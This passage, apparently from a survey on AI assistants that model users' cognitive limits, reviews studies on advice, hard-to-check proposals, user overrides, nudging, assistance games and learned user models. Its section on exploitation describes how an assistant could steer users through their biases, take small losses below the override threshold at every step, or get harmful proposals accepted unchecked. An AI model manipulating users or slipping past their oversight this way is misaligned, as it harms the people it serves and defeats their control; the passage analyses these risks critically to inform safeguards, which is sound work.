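Advice performed almost as well as automation that was given the true goal. An assistant that assumed users were unbiased raised the reward by 51.8, and inferring the bias added another 10.0, about a sixth of the total gain. That second gain was statistically significant, but a designer would have to weigh it against the extra work of modelling the user's limits.

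Advice also took the most user time because the user made all 50 decisions. An assistant that acted on its initial assumptions was best for users who wanted to make no decisions. The hybrid did best when the user made between 19 and 49 decisions.

De Peuter and Kaski think advice beat automation mainly because users ignore bad advice, whereas a bad automatic decision takes effect. The advising assistant also inferred goals slightly more accurately in the day-trip task, but they consider the difference too small to explain the result. Their explanation fits the simulations, but the simulated users ignored bad advice because the researchers had built them to do so, as the park and museum example shows. Real people also reject good advice. De Peuter and Kaski cite a 2015 study by Elmalech and colleagues, in which people who misunderstood a problem turned down advice that was in their interest.

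De Peuter and Kaski also gave the assistant a correct model of how its simulated users planned and responded to advice, except for the parameters it had to infer. They did not test what happens when the part they supplied is wrong, and they think a perfect model of a real person is unlikely.

### Suggestions that are hard to check

In the two-stage model, the user can compare any suggestion with their own idea almost without effort. That is reasonable when the assistant suggests a museum, but not when it suggests a rewritten program. Zhu and colleagues therefore study an assistant that has to consider whether the user can evaluate its proposal.

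Their acceptance rule follows from the information-cost model in two steps. With only two responses, the model gives the odds of accepting as

$$\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})} = \frac{p_0(\text{accept})}{p_0(\text{reject})}\; e^{\kappa \Delta V}.$$

Zhu and colleagues then assume that the default odds fall as the size of the change $d$ increases, and set them to $e^{-\kappa\rho\, g(d)}$. Multiplying the two gives odds of $e^{\kappa[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]}$, which is the acceptance rule from the previous section. Unlike the first step, which is derived, this second step is a modelling choice, which they support with research showing that people prefer the status quo more strongly when the proposed change is larger.

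Acceptance is more likely than rejection when the gain $\Delta V$ exceeds the evaluation cost $\rho\, g(d)$. To learn $\rho$, however, the assistant should often make a proposal that the user will probably reject. *Fisher information* measures how much a response tells the assistant about $\rho$. In this model it is

$$I = \kappa^2\, g(d)^2\, P(\text{accept})\, P(\text{reject}).$$

The product of the two probabilities is largest when the user is equally likely to accept or reject. But $g(d)^2$ keeps growing with the size of the change, because $\rho$ matters more for larger changes. The most informative proposal is therefore a larger change than the one with even odds.

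In the paper's example, a change of size $t$ is worth $t$ to the user and takes $0.5t^2$ of effort to evaluate, with $\kappa = 1$. The third column below is for a second user, who finds changes easier to evaluate.

| Size $t$ | Accepts if $\rho = 0.5$ | Accepts if $\rho = 0.3$ | Information at $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 12.1 |
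| 4 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.3 |

The odds are even at $t = 2$, but the information peaks close to $t = 3$, where the first user rejects the proposal 82% of the time. The third column shows why. Both users usually accept a change of size 1 and nearly always reject one of size 5, so the assistant learns little from those answers about which user it has. At size 3, their acceptance rates differ by 39 percentage points.

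Learning in this way reduces the user's immediate gain. A proposal of size 2 gains the first user 1.0 on average, the most that any single proposal can, while a proposal of size 3 gains only 0.55. The extra information is worth this loss only if the assistant will make enough later proposals to use it.

Zhu and colleagues built a planner that makes this trade-off by looking two proposals ahead. For each possible proposal, it computes how either answer would change the assistant's beliefs, then finds the best follow-up in each case. They tested it on simulated users moving around a small map, where a shared corridor led to four branches and the user wanted to reach the end of one. The assistant could make five proposals, each naming any point on the map. More distant points were harder to evaluate.

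When evaluation was difficult, the two-step planner reached the user's goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for a short-sighted planner that also learned about the individual user. The short-sighted planner kept proposing jumps of six steps, and users accepted fewer than 8% of them in the first four rounds. The two-step planner started with jumps of four steps and shortened them to about two by the fourth round, when users accepted 66%.

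This advantage disappeared when evaluation took little effort, because users could then check distant proposals and the short-sighted planner did at least as well. It also disappeared when the shared corridor was already valuable to the user, since easy, generic suggestions were good enough.

A further test in the paper's appendix makes the result harder to interpret. Another planner also looked two proposals ahead, but planned as if it would learn nothing from the first answer. It succeeded in 76.5% of runs, 25 percentage points more than the planner that anticipated learning. Zhu and colleagues explain that users' answers in this task are informative anyway, so planning to learn from them is partly redundant. That would explain a tie better than a gap this large. The corridor task is good evidence for looking ahead and taking into account the effort of evaluating proposals, but not for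 planning to learn.

A second task isolated the value of planning to learn. The assistant could make only two proposals, and the user had two possible destinations. The user valued their favourite at 5 and the other at 4, so proposing either one revealed little about which they preferred. A point on the way to the favourite was worth 1, while the matching point on the other path was worth −3. The planner that anticipated learning always proposed one of these intermediate points first, then used the answer to choose a destination. It reached the favourite in 81.5% of runs, compared with 55.0% for the short-sighted planner and 55.5% for the planner that looked ahead without anticipating learning. But since the other destination was nearly as good, the average value to the user rose only from 4.53 to 4.73.

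Both tasks used simulated users who followed exactly the response rule the assistant assumed. Nobody has shown that real people reject proposals in this pattern, or that they would tolerate an assistant that makes proposals it expects them to reject.

### When the user can override the assistant

In a self-driving car, the assistant acts unless the user stops it. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, model this arrangement. ("Centaur" is their word for a human and an AI system acting as one.) The assistant announces each action, and the user either allows it or overrides it with another. Overriding takes some effort, with a cost of $c$. The user overrides action $a'$ when

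$$V(s) - Q(s, a') > c.$$

The left-hand side is how much the user thinks they would lose by letting the action go ahead. To keep the calculation simple, the model assumes that users optimistically expect the assistant to agree with them from the next step onwards.

The walk past the donut shop shows how an assistant can use this rule. At the start, the naive person thought the long route to the café was only 0.4 worse than the short one. At the shop's door, they thought carrying on to the café was 3.7 worse than going in. If this person overrides the assistant only when its choice looks more than 1 worse than the alternative, they will accept the detour but will not let the assistant take them past the shop. The assistant should therefore take the long route, even though the short one would be better for a user who could resist temptation.

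Çelikok and colleagues simulated a similar journey in which the assistant had to infer both the user's impatience and their override cost. With a medium override cost, the assistant first tried the direct route, and the user overrode it to stop for a doughnut. In later attempts it took a detour that was two steps longer, and the user didn't override it. When the override cost was very low, the user stopped for a doughnut whatever the assistant did, and when it was high, the assistant could take the direct route.

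In a second simulation, the user greatly overestimated the risk that their movements would go wrong, and so avoided useful ones. The assistant worked this out within about 10 of the 100 steps, then did better than the user alone and better than an assistant that ignored the user's likely reactions. When the researchers instead made the user right about the risks and the assistant wrong, the assistant learned from the user's overrides to act much as the user would have. This is useful, but it depends on overrides being easy, as they were here. A user who found intervening tiring would let more of the assistant's mistakes through.

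Sometimes the assistant can't help because the user doesn't trust its evidence. Çelikok and colleagues call this the belief alignment problem. In their example, a rover collects valuable rocks and can test them from a distance. The assistant knows that the sensor is accurate, but the user thinks it is nearly useless and won't let the rover pick up a rock without testing it up close. If the user believes that a reading is right 55% of the time, the rover needs 11 "good" readings in a row to raise the user's confidence that the rock is valuable from 50% to 90%. If driving to the rock takes less time than that, the assistant should just drive there. Çelikok and colleagues show that in some tasks, convincing the user takes more time than the better plan would save.

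They also cite some evidence that advice should allow for what people will accept. In the study by Elmalech and colleagues, people sometimes did better with an adviser that occasionally gave suboptimal advice than with one that always recommended the best action.

### Making it easier to think

An assistant can also leave the choice itself unchanged and change how much effort it takes to choose well. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) defines a *nudge* as a change to the effort that particular mental operations require. A good nudge makes the most useful thinking easier, so a person who uses their effort sensibly will do more of it.

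In the earlier choice between two routes, checking the unknown one gained the person 1.25 on average but took effort worth 2, so they didn't check and got 5. If an assistant displays that route's travel time next to the other's, the effort might fall to 0.5. The person would then check and get 6.25 − 0.5 = 5.75 on average. The assistant hasn't recommended either route, and doesn't need to know which one the person would prefer. The memory-aware assistant's reminders similarly restore information the user needs for their own decision.

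The optimal nudge is the change that most improves the expected outcome, given a model of how people allocate their effort. Designers usually rely on intuition to choose nudges, but a program can search for the optimal one automatically. For example, it can choose which few values to reveal in a large table of options.

Unlike the planners above, this method has been tested in experiments with people. The fuller account, *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023), describes experiments in which participants had to uncover information before choosing, so the researchers could see what each person considered. The results supported the model's predictions, and the computed nudges improved people's decisions more than nudges based on simple intuitive rules. This is good evidence that a model of cognitive limits can improve help for real users. However, the researchers set the values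 of the options, so they didn't have to infer what anyone wanted.

*Nudges for Thinkers* criticises much nudge theory for treating people as lazy and largely unaware of why they act, and argues that they are "active agents in determining their behaviour". According to the Psychonomic Society's *You should read this article*, this account implies that a nudge towards healthy food can work well if customers agree with the shop about what is healthy and want to eat healthily. On this view, a computed nudge would fail if the assistant had misunderstood what the user cares about, even if it had modelled their limits well.

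### Could an assistant exploit the limits it models?

The more accurately an assistant models someone's weaknesses, the better it can help them, but the same knowledge could be used to steer them. Suppose a person walking to a café for lunch would be tempted by a donut shop on the quickest route. An assistant working for that person takes the longer route to avoid the shop. With the same information, an assistant working for the shop could recommend the quickest route because it expects the person to stop for a donut. A travel site could similarly use a model of mental effort to predict which fares customers won't bother to check.

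De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that an assistant with an accurate user model might exploit the user's biases to weaken their control. They reply that advice protects the user in two ways that automation does not. The user makes the decision and can refuse the advice, and the assistant has to make itself understood because it can only succeed by convincing the user.

People resist unhelpful influence to some extent. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, a study that compares AI agents with people, includes a task in which the display highlights one row of a table of hidden values. People looked at that row first 94% of the time when it was the most informative place to start. When it was not, many noticed that the highlighting was unhelpful, but people still looked there first 57% of the time.

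The option to refuse advice also protects users less than it seems to, because they judge the advice with the same limits that the assistant has modelled. They are least likely to refuse advice that fits their biases. The optimistic baker in the earlier example planned for 25 croissants when about 23 would have been best, and would see nothing wrong if a flour supplier's assistant advised 25.

Another weakness is that small losses can add up. In the override model, the user allows any action whose apparent loss is smaller than the loss from intervening, and expects the assistant to agree with them afterwards. If intervening means a loss of 0.2, an assistant could take almost 0.2 from the user at every step. Over 100 steps, the user could lose nearly 20 without ever thinking it worth intervening.

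Users also need to check a proposal to know whether to refuse it. Zhu and colleagues assume that people tend to reject what they can't easily evaluate, a habit that protects them from harmful changes hidden in large proposals. But some people may approve whatever they can't check. Suppose someone accepts 90% of proposals by default, and the assistant proposes a change that is worth −2 to them. With $\kappa = 1$, the information-cost rule gives odds of $9e^{-2} = 1.2$ that they accept it, or a 55% chance.

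These problems are much less serious when the assistant is working for the user and is merely mistaken. Its errors will only sometimes match the user's blind spots, and the user's refusals will help to correct them. But an assistant working for somebody else can choose errors the user will miss. Safeguards then have to come from outside the conversation, such as rules about whose goal the assistant may pursue and who may see the user model.

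An assistant could also teach users to plan better. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* proposes calculating the best strategy for someone with limited time and attention, then teaching it to them. A person who learns to plan past the donut shop doesn't need the detour, and the shop's assistant can no longer exploit their impatience. Teaching won't work for every limit, since practice may not do much for a poor memory. A company that profits from a customer's bias also has a reason to keep nudging them instead of teaching them to overcome it.

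## What changes when the user also reasons about the assistant?

The planners in the last section mostly worked with users who respond to each suggestion by a fixed rule. Such a user may refuse distant museums or large rewrites, but doesn't consider how the assistant will react to the refusal. After a few weeks with a real assistant, most people have some idea of how it reacts and start to choose their actions accordingly. Their behaviour then depends on the assistant as well as on their goals and limits.

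### Why a fixed user model stops working

Suppose "Print" is the ninth item in a menu. An assistant has learned from new users that people read menus from the top, so it moves "Print" to the top to spare them eight wrong items. This works for new users, but someone who has used the program for a month goes straight to the ninth position, finds something else there, and has to start reading. A week later they know the new position, and the assistant's records no longer match how they use the menu.

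A user who adapts breaks the assumption that the assistant's environment stays fixed. Each improvement to the assistant changes the problem it is solving, which Gori and colleagues call "an ever-moving target", and the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer hold.

It also becomes hard to tell whether the user or the assistant is responsible for a good result. Suppose an email assistant sends one in ten important messages to the junk folder. The user notices and starts checking the folder every morning, so every important message still gets an answer. If the assistant measures its success by answered messages, it gets a perfect score, and that score might not change even if its error rate tripled. To detect the problem, the assistant needs a model of the user that predicts what would happen without the morning check and counts the check as a burden on the user.

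### A game with two players

Gori and colleagues therefore describe assistance as a *partially observable stochastic game*, in which the user $U$ and the assistant $A$ are both players. The game consists of

$$\big(\mathcal{I},\ \mathcal{S},\ \{\mathcal{A}_i\},\ T,\ \{R_i\},\ \{\Omega_i\},\ \{O_i\}\big).$$

$\mathcal{I}$ is the set of players, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state after the players' actions. Each player $i$ has a set of actions $\mathcal{A}_i$, a reward function $R_i$ and a set of possible observations $\Omega_i$, and $O_i$ gives the probability of each observation. A state has three parts, $s = (s_T, s_U, s_A)$. For an email assistant, $s_T$ is the inbox, $s_U$ includes which messages matter to the user and what the user expects the assistant to do, and $s_A$ includes the assistant's current estimate of $s_U$.

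Write $\pi_U$ and $\pi_A$ for the two players' policies. The best assistant is the one whose policy earns the user the most reward in total:

$$\pi_A^* = \arg\max_{\pi_A} J_U(\pi_U, \pi_A), \qquad J_U(\pi_U, \pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k r_{U,k}\Big].$$

Here $r_{U,k}$ is the user's reward at step $k$. The assistant's reward $R_A$ can differ from the user's. For example, an assistant might give more weight to the long term than an impatient user does. The notation also fits a music service that earns money from listening time.

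Solving the game exactly is impractical except in tiny cases. Suppose each player has two possible actions and two possible observations, and makes five decisions. A policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations the player might have seen so far. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 such sequences, so each player has $2^{31}$, or about 2.1 billion, possible policies, and there are about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ pairs of policies. Even when both players share one reward function, the problem is NEXP-complete, a harder class than that of the single-agent planning problems in the last section.

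Fixing one player's policy makes the problem much smaller:

| User's policy | Assistant's policy | What is left to solve | What designers use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Nothing | Simulating how well the two work together |
| Unknown | Known | A single-agent problem for the user | Predicting how people will adapt to a design |
| Known | Unknown | A single-agent problem for the assistant | Designing the assistant |
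| Unknown | Unknown | The whole game | Letting both learn at once |

The model of someone searching a menu belongs in the second row, because the menu stays fixed while a program learns how to search it. Most of the planners in the last section belong in the third row, though the user's policy $\pi_U$ still has a few unknown parameters. Once $\pi_U$ is fixed, the assistant faces one unchanging environment, so ordinary planning methods apply.

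Gori and colleagues expect that real assistants will nearly always have to run on a single-agent version of the problem, but they still recommend that designers start from two agents. Designers who do so include the user's goals and beliefs in the single-agent version as hidden quantities for the assistant to infer. Otherwise, the user's decisions enter it only as noise.

### Acting to teach

The best-known game of this kind is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. A person and an assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person also knows that the assistant is learning from them, so they may have reason to act differently from the person in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, who acts as if alone.

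Say a person picks the first song of a ten-song playlist, and an assistant picks the other nine. The person slightly prefers jazz to rock but tires of either, so they would enjoy a mixture most. As the first song, jazz is worth 5 points to them and jazz-rock is worth 4. If they pick jazz, the assistant will add nine more jazz songs, worth 3 points each, for a total of 5 + 27 = 32. If they pick jazz-rock, it will add a mixture worth 4 points each, for a total of 4 + 36 = 40. The person should therefore start with jazz-rock, giving up a point on the first song to show the assistant that they want a mixture. An observer who assumed they were simply picking the song they liked most would wrongly conclude that jazz-rock is their favourite kind of music.

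In the scheme above, this is a game in which both players receive the same rewards and see the whole state of the world, and only the reward function is hidden. Gori and colleagues explain that it reduces to a single-agent problem with a hidden user state. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that teaching by the person and learning by the assistant emerge from the best solution to the game, so nobody has to program the teaching. They cite work from 2020 in which neural networks trained on such a game developed ways to ask questions and share information.

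The best solution may require a code that no real person would use. In one of their examples, a user chooses between two computers that both lack a graphics processor, while the assistant wants to know whether the user generally prefers machines that have one. A perfect pair of players could agree that choosing computer 1 means "yes" and choosing computer 2 means "no", but a real user would just choose the computer they like better. An assistant that expected the code would misread that choice as an answer about graphics processors.

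### What should a noisy user see?

In these games the assistant can also influence what the user observes, and Emmons and colleagues show that a user's mistakes affect what it has reason to reveal. A user must choose between two settings. One is worthless, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A manual states which setting is better and by how much, while a summary states only which is better. A perfectly rational user does equally well with either. A softmax user with $\beta = 1$ does not:

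| What the user reads | Values compared | Picks the better setting | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 (on average) and 0 | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 and 0 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 and 0 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The two manual rows average 3.86, so an assistant that maximises this user's reward should show the summary, even though the assistant has no private information and has exactly the same goal as the user.

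Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by noting that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include length. The effect comes entirely from the softmax assumption that people make mistakes more often when less is at stake. Withholding information from real users on that basis would be rash, and the paper includes no experiments with people.

In the paper's simulation, a user picks one of five products, and the assistant knows something extra about two of them but can communicate only by hiding products. When the user chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which amounts to making the choice for them. With more reliable users, hiding that many wasted too much of the users' own knowledge. An assistant that underestimates its user would therefore hide too much. A user who knows the assistant's policy can allow for the hiding and keep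 accurate, if less certain, beliefs, but few users know the policy that well.

### How many steps ahead do people think about each other?

If the user and the assistant each model the other, the reasoning could go on forever. Economists who study games use a simple model, called *level-k*, to stop it. A level 0 player acts without thinking about anyone else. A level 1 player makes the best response to level 0 players, a level 2 player makes the best response to level 1 players, and so on.

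The usual illustration is a contest in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level 0 players average 50, a level 1 player says 33 and a level 2 player says 22. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0, which would rarely win against real people.

The *cognitive hierarchy* model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) changes one assumption. Each player thinks the others are spread over all the lower levels, instead of all being one level down. A level 2 player who expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1 predicts an average of 40 and says 27. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fitted the data from many games.

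This makes depth of reasoning about others another cognitive limit, which an assistant could estimate as it would a planning budget. In the colour-naming game described earlier, the speakers who seemed to think about their listener did so only in the hardest rounds. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, likewise remark that people rarely go through many levels of such reasoning in practice, and neither do most of the systems they survey.

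A couple of steps are already enough to change what an action means. Like the listener who skips a guilty pleasure, a viewer in an example by Cen and colleagues ignores an enjoyable cat video to avoid a feed full of cats. To put invented numbers on this, take three kinds of viewer. *Fans* would love a feed full of cats, *casual* viewers like a cat video now and then, and the rest dislike them. An ordinary feed is worth 6 to everybody. A feed full of cats is worth 9 to fans, 3 to casual viewers and 0 to the rest. An ordinary feed with two extra cat videos is worth 7, 6.5 and 5. Pressing "like" is worth 1 in itself to those who enjoyed the video and −1 to those who didn't. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a "like" depends heavily on what the viewer thinks it will do:

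| What the viewer thinks a "like" does | Fan | Casual | Dislikes cats | Chance that a viewer who gives no "like" enjoys cat videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Fills the feed with cats | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Adds two cat videos | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The last column starts from equal numbers of each kind of viewer, so the chance was 0.67 before the service saw the response. If viewers think that a "like" fills the feed, the service learns fairly little from a missing "like", because casual viewers withhold it almost as reliably as people who dislike cats. A "like" is very informative and raises the probability that the viewer is a fan to 0.89.

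Now suppose the service takes this into account and adds only two cat videos after a "like". Casual viewers who know about the change no longer have a reason to hold back, so a missing "like" from them is good evidence of dislike again, but those who don't know still hold back. To interpret a missing "like", the service needs to know what the viewer thinks the service does, as well as what they want and how far ahead they plan. This adds to the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because a viewer who suddenly starts pressing "like" on cat videos may have come to enjoy them, or may only have changed their mind about how the service responds to a "like".

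The music-player experiment suggests that people already hold such theories. Participants who heard that the algorithm mainly tracks listening time gave 3.0 fewer "likes" and "dislikes" than participants who heard nothing about it, although their instructions never mentioned those buttons. Apparently people assume by default that the algorithm uses the buttons. In the survey afterwards, some participants described browsing in private mode or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

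One result fits the planning model less well. If people steer to get better recommendations, information about the algorithm should most affect those who expect recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Some of the steering may be a habit carried over from other platforms. If so, a model that recalculates the viewer's best plan for each new algorithm would predict too much change in behaviour.

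### Guessing a word with a user who steers

Peltola, Celikok and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems*, gave real people a search system like the simulated one in the first section, which expects its user to steer it with their answers. A list of numbers $x_k$ describes each item $k$, and a list of weights $w$ describes what the user is after, so that $x_k^{\mathsf T} w$ measures how relevant the item is. A user who plans one question ahead gives answer $a$ to a question about item $i$ with probability

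$$P(a \mid i, w) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_k p(k \mid i, a)\; x_k^{\mathsf T} w\Big).$$

The term $p(k \mid i, a)$ is the user's estimate of how likely the system is to ask about item $k$ next. The user now considers only the next question, not the relevance of the current item.

For example, suppose the user is thinking of "violin" and the system asks about "wood". Wood is only slightly relevant, so a passive user would probably say "no". But if a planning user expects the next question to have an average relevance of 0.6 after a "yes" and 0.2 after a "no", they say "yes" 88% of the time with $\beta = 5$. A system that took this answer at face value would look for things that resemble wood, whereas one with the planning model would infer only that the user prefers the questions a "yes" would lead to.

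The recursion stops there, with a user who thinks the system takes answers at face value and a system that reasons one step further. Even so, the computation grows quickly. To follow a user who looks four questions ahead among 100 items, the system would have to consider $100^4$, or 100 million, sequences of questions for each possible answer. Peltola and colleagues replace the possible next items with one weighted average item, so only the user's answers branch and the system has to consider only eight sequences. In simulations where users and models matched, looking further ahead helped, and results improved markedly between two questions and three.

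Ten university researchers then played a guessing game with two versions of the system, one using the passive model and the other using a mixture of the passive and planning models. Each participant played the same 20 words with each version, with one round of 15 questions per word. Participants knew the target word and had to help the system find it as fast as possible, with an extra cinema ticket for doing well. The order of the two versions was random, and participants didn't know which one they were using.

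The version with the mixture asked about more relevant words, and its lead was statistically significant (p < 0.01) after 12 questions. There is also some direct evidence of steering. Before the game, participants rated how relevant every word was to every other. When the researchers generated answers from these ratings, performance was worse than with the answers people gave during play, which suggests that people changed their answers once they were dealing with the system.

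Peltola and colleagues say they cannot conclude that the improvement came from users having a useful idea of how the system worked. A mixture might also do better because it gives each answer slightly less weight. Çelikok and colleagues, in their shorter account of the same study, call the better version an "active user model", but nobody tested a purely active one on people. The mixture was probably the wise choice, given the earlier simulations of users who only report their tastes. The result is encouraging for a first attempt, but the ten participants were researchers who had been explicitly told to help the system.

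### Leaving things for the user to work out

Users can also reason about what an assistant tells them. If a colleague who knows that you are worried about one particular drone says "battery low", you know which drone they mean. A listener's belief that a message $u$ refers to a problem $p$ is

$$L(p \mid u) \propto S(u \mid p)\, P(p),$$

where $P(p)$ is what the listener expected beforehand and $S(u \mid p)$ is the probability that the speaker would choose those words for that problem.

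In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested whether people infer what a speaker leaves unsaid when the speaker is a machine and time is short. Participants watched 24 changing numbers for four drones and clicked on any number that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. A briefing beforehand covered either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. Each participant saw 20 scenes, ten with each kind of briefing, and the analysis covered 114 people.

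A voice assistant helped them. For 56 participants, it announced each problem in full, in the order they arose, until its speaking time ran out, and then it only beeped. For the other 58, a planner used a model of what the participant already knew to decide which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail. The assistant might say only "battery low" to someone whose briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, and use the time saved to mention a problem they didn't know about.

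| Measure | Full alerts | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Problems caught after a thin briefing | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Problems caught after a thorough briefing | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Alerts given for problems missing from the briefing | 38.3% | 94.1% |
| Late problems caught | 47.3% | 89.5% |
| Scenes in which participants found the assistant helpful | 83.8% | 92.9% |

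The difference after a thorough briefing was not statistically significant.

People coped well with the short alerts. Their first click after one was correct 92.7% of the time, although the words alone would have led to a correct click only 29.0% of the time. By the end of the scene, they had found a right answer for 95.3% of short alerts and 97.9% of full ones. They took about 0.6 seconds longer to answer after a short alert ended, but the alert was more than a second shorter, so they reached the answer about half a second sooner. They didn't report the task as more demanding or frustrating, although one participant complained that partial answers slowed them down.

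These are the strongest results with real users in this section, but it is less clear that participants were reasoning about the assistant. For example, a participant's briefing might make them 85% sure that a "battery low" alert would mean drone 3, with 5% for each of the others. If they treat the words as equally likely whichever drone is in trouble, they stay at 85%. If they instead reason that the assistant leaves out the drone's number 90% of the time when it expects them to know the answer, and 10% of the time otherwise, their confidence rises to 98%. Either way they click on drone 3 first, so the experiment can't show which way they reasoned. It does show that people combine a machine's incomplete message with what they already know, and an assistant may not need them to do more than that.

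Because the researchers controlled the briefings, the planner also had an accurate model of what participants had been told, which a real assistant would lack. It differed from the other assistant in which problems it mentioned and when, as well as in its wording, so the short wording may explain only part of its success. Das and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also cite an experiment in which people read less into an ambiguous message when they believed it came from ChatGPT instead of a person.

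The results with people also differed from the researchers' earlier tests of the planner on simulated listeners. The simulations predicted that listeners who already knew the most would benefit most, because they could fill in the most gaps, but the people who benefited most were those who knew the least. An assistant tuned only on simulated users could easily have directed its help at the wrong group.

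### When both sides keep adapting

In the studies so far, the system did not change how it worked while people got used to it. Nikolaidis and colleagues modelled mutual adaptation, in which a person and a robot each adjust to the other, and assumed that the person adapts based on a limited memory of recent events. Gori and colleagues describe how this two-agent problem reduces to a single-agent one in which the robot observes part of the state and must infer the rest.

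An invented example shows how such a model would guide an assistant. A user files documents by date, and the assistant wants to file them by project. Agreeing on dates is worth 3 a day, agreeing on projects is worth 5, and disagreeing is worth nothing. Ten days remain. If the assistant gives in at once, the total is 30. If it insists for one day, and gives in afterwards unless the user has switched, the expected total is

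$$\alpha \times 45 + (1-\alpha) \times 27 = 27 + 18\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the user switches. Insisting is worthwhile if $\alpha$ is above 1/6.

The assistant doesn't know $\alpha$ but learns about it by insisting. Suppose half of users are stubborn and switch with probability 0.1, and the other half are flexible and switch with probability 0.8.

| Day | Average chance that the user switches | Chance needed to make insisting worthwhile | Best choice |
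|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.17 | Insist |
| 2, after one refusal | 0.23 | 0.19 | Insist |
| 3, after two refusals | 0.13 | 0.21 | Give in |

The user's limited memory keeps this calculation small. The user and the assistant can each file in two ways, so each day has four possible combinations. That gives 64 possible histories for a user who remembers three days, and over a million for one who remembers ten. The assistant also assumes in this calculation that filing by project is better for this user. If it is wrong, it will spend two days trying to talk the user out of a sensible habit.

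A designer can treat other kinds of change in the same way, by including whatever changes in the user's hidden state. The user's skill, or their beliefs about the assistant, then develop by a rule, and if that rule is fixed, the user is again a fixed part of a larger problem. This requires the designer to know the rule. Four-in-a-row players planned about a quarter of a move deeper with each session, but nobody knows whether the same rate would hold for someone learning to use a spreadsheet.

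Another difficulty is that people may never test their beliefs about the assistant. If the casual viewer is 90% sure that a "like" fills the feed with cats, they press the button after only about one cat video in six. If the service has since become more careful, they may not find out for a long time, and until then the service keeps receiving misleading data.

Zahedi and colleagues describe two ways for an AI system to handle a gap between what it does and what the person thinks it does. The system can follow the person's expectations, or it can communicate to correct them. The service could keep interpreting missing "likes" with caution, or it could state next to the button that a "like" adds a couple of similar videos. If the viewer believes the notice, the probability that they press "like" on a cat video they enjoyed rises from 0.16 to 0.82, and the service no longer has to infer what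 they think a "like" does.

Such explanations work only while they remain true. Emmons and colleagues prove that a user can keep accurate beliefs about an assistant that keeps updating itself if they know how it started and the rule by which it changes. Hardly anyone could know both for a modern recommender. Peltola and colleagues conclude that predictability matters for the system's statistical model as well as for the user's comfort, because the system can use a user's theory of it only if the user can form one. A designer might therefore accept a slightly less capable assistant that rarely changes and announces when it does, because the user and the assistant could each more easily learn what the other is doing.

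## Could a model learned from human data replace explicit goals and limits?

Modelling a user who forgets, plans only so far ahead and reasons about the assistant takes a lot of theory, any part of which may be wrong. A designer could instead record what many people do and train a neural network to predict what a person will do next, without giving it any concept of a goal or a planning budget. Explicit models are not so much more accurate that they rule out this approach. In chess, for example, inferring how long players think improved predictions only slightly.

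An assistant needs more from a user model than good predictions on familiar data. The model also has to predict behaviour for new people and tasks, separate what users want from what they do by mistake, and predict how they will respond to a kind of help that nobody has offered them yet.

### Copying people in a shared kitchen

The simplest learned user model imitates people. *Behaviour cloning* trains a network on records of people's actions to estimate how likely a person is to take each action in each situation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it.

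Game-playing agents at the time often learned by playing with copies of themselves. This works in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help. In a cooperative game, an agent that relies on a perfect partner can do very badly when the partner makes a mistake. Carroll and colleagues' self-trained agents also learned habits that only their copies shared. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, so a person might start filling the bottom pot while the agent waited for them to serve soup from the top.

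The researchers recorded about 16 two-person games in each kitchen, used half of this data to train a clone that imitated the players, and then trained a new agent to score well with the clone. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the self-trained agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two.

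So even a crude copy of human behaviour is better than assuming that people play like the agent. The study did not compare the clone with a model of goals and limits, though. The clone was also a very poor model of people in two of the kitchens, and it sometimes repeated a useless action until a hand-written rule made it move at random. Nor could it adapt to a partner. Real players learned the agent's habits during a game and kept out of its way, but an agent trained with the clone could not learn that people do this.

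### Training with varied artificial partners

Later researchers tried to train agents without human data. In Fictitious Co-Play, an agent trains with a pool of other artificial agents, in the hope that if it can work with all of them, it can work with a person. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) uses partners designed to follow different conventions, which are shared ways of coordinating, such as always walking round the kitchen clockwise.

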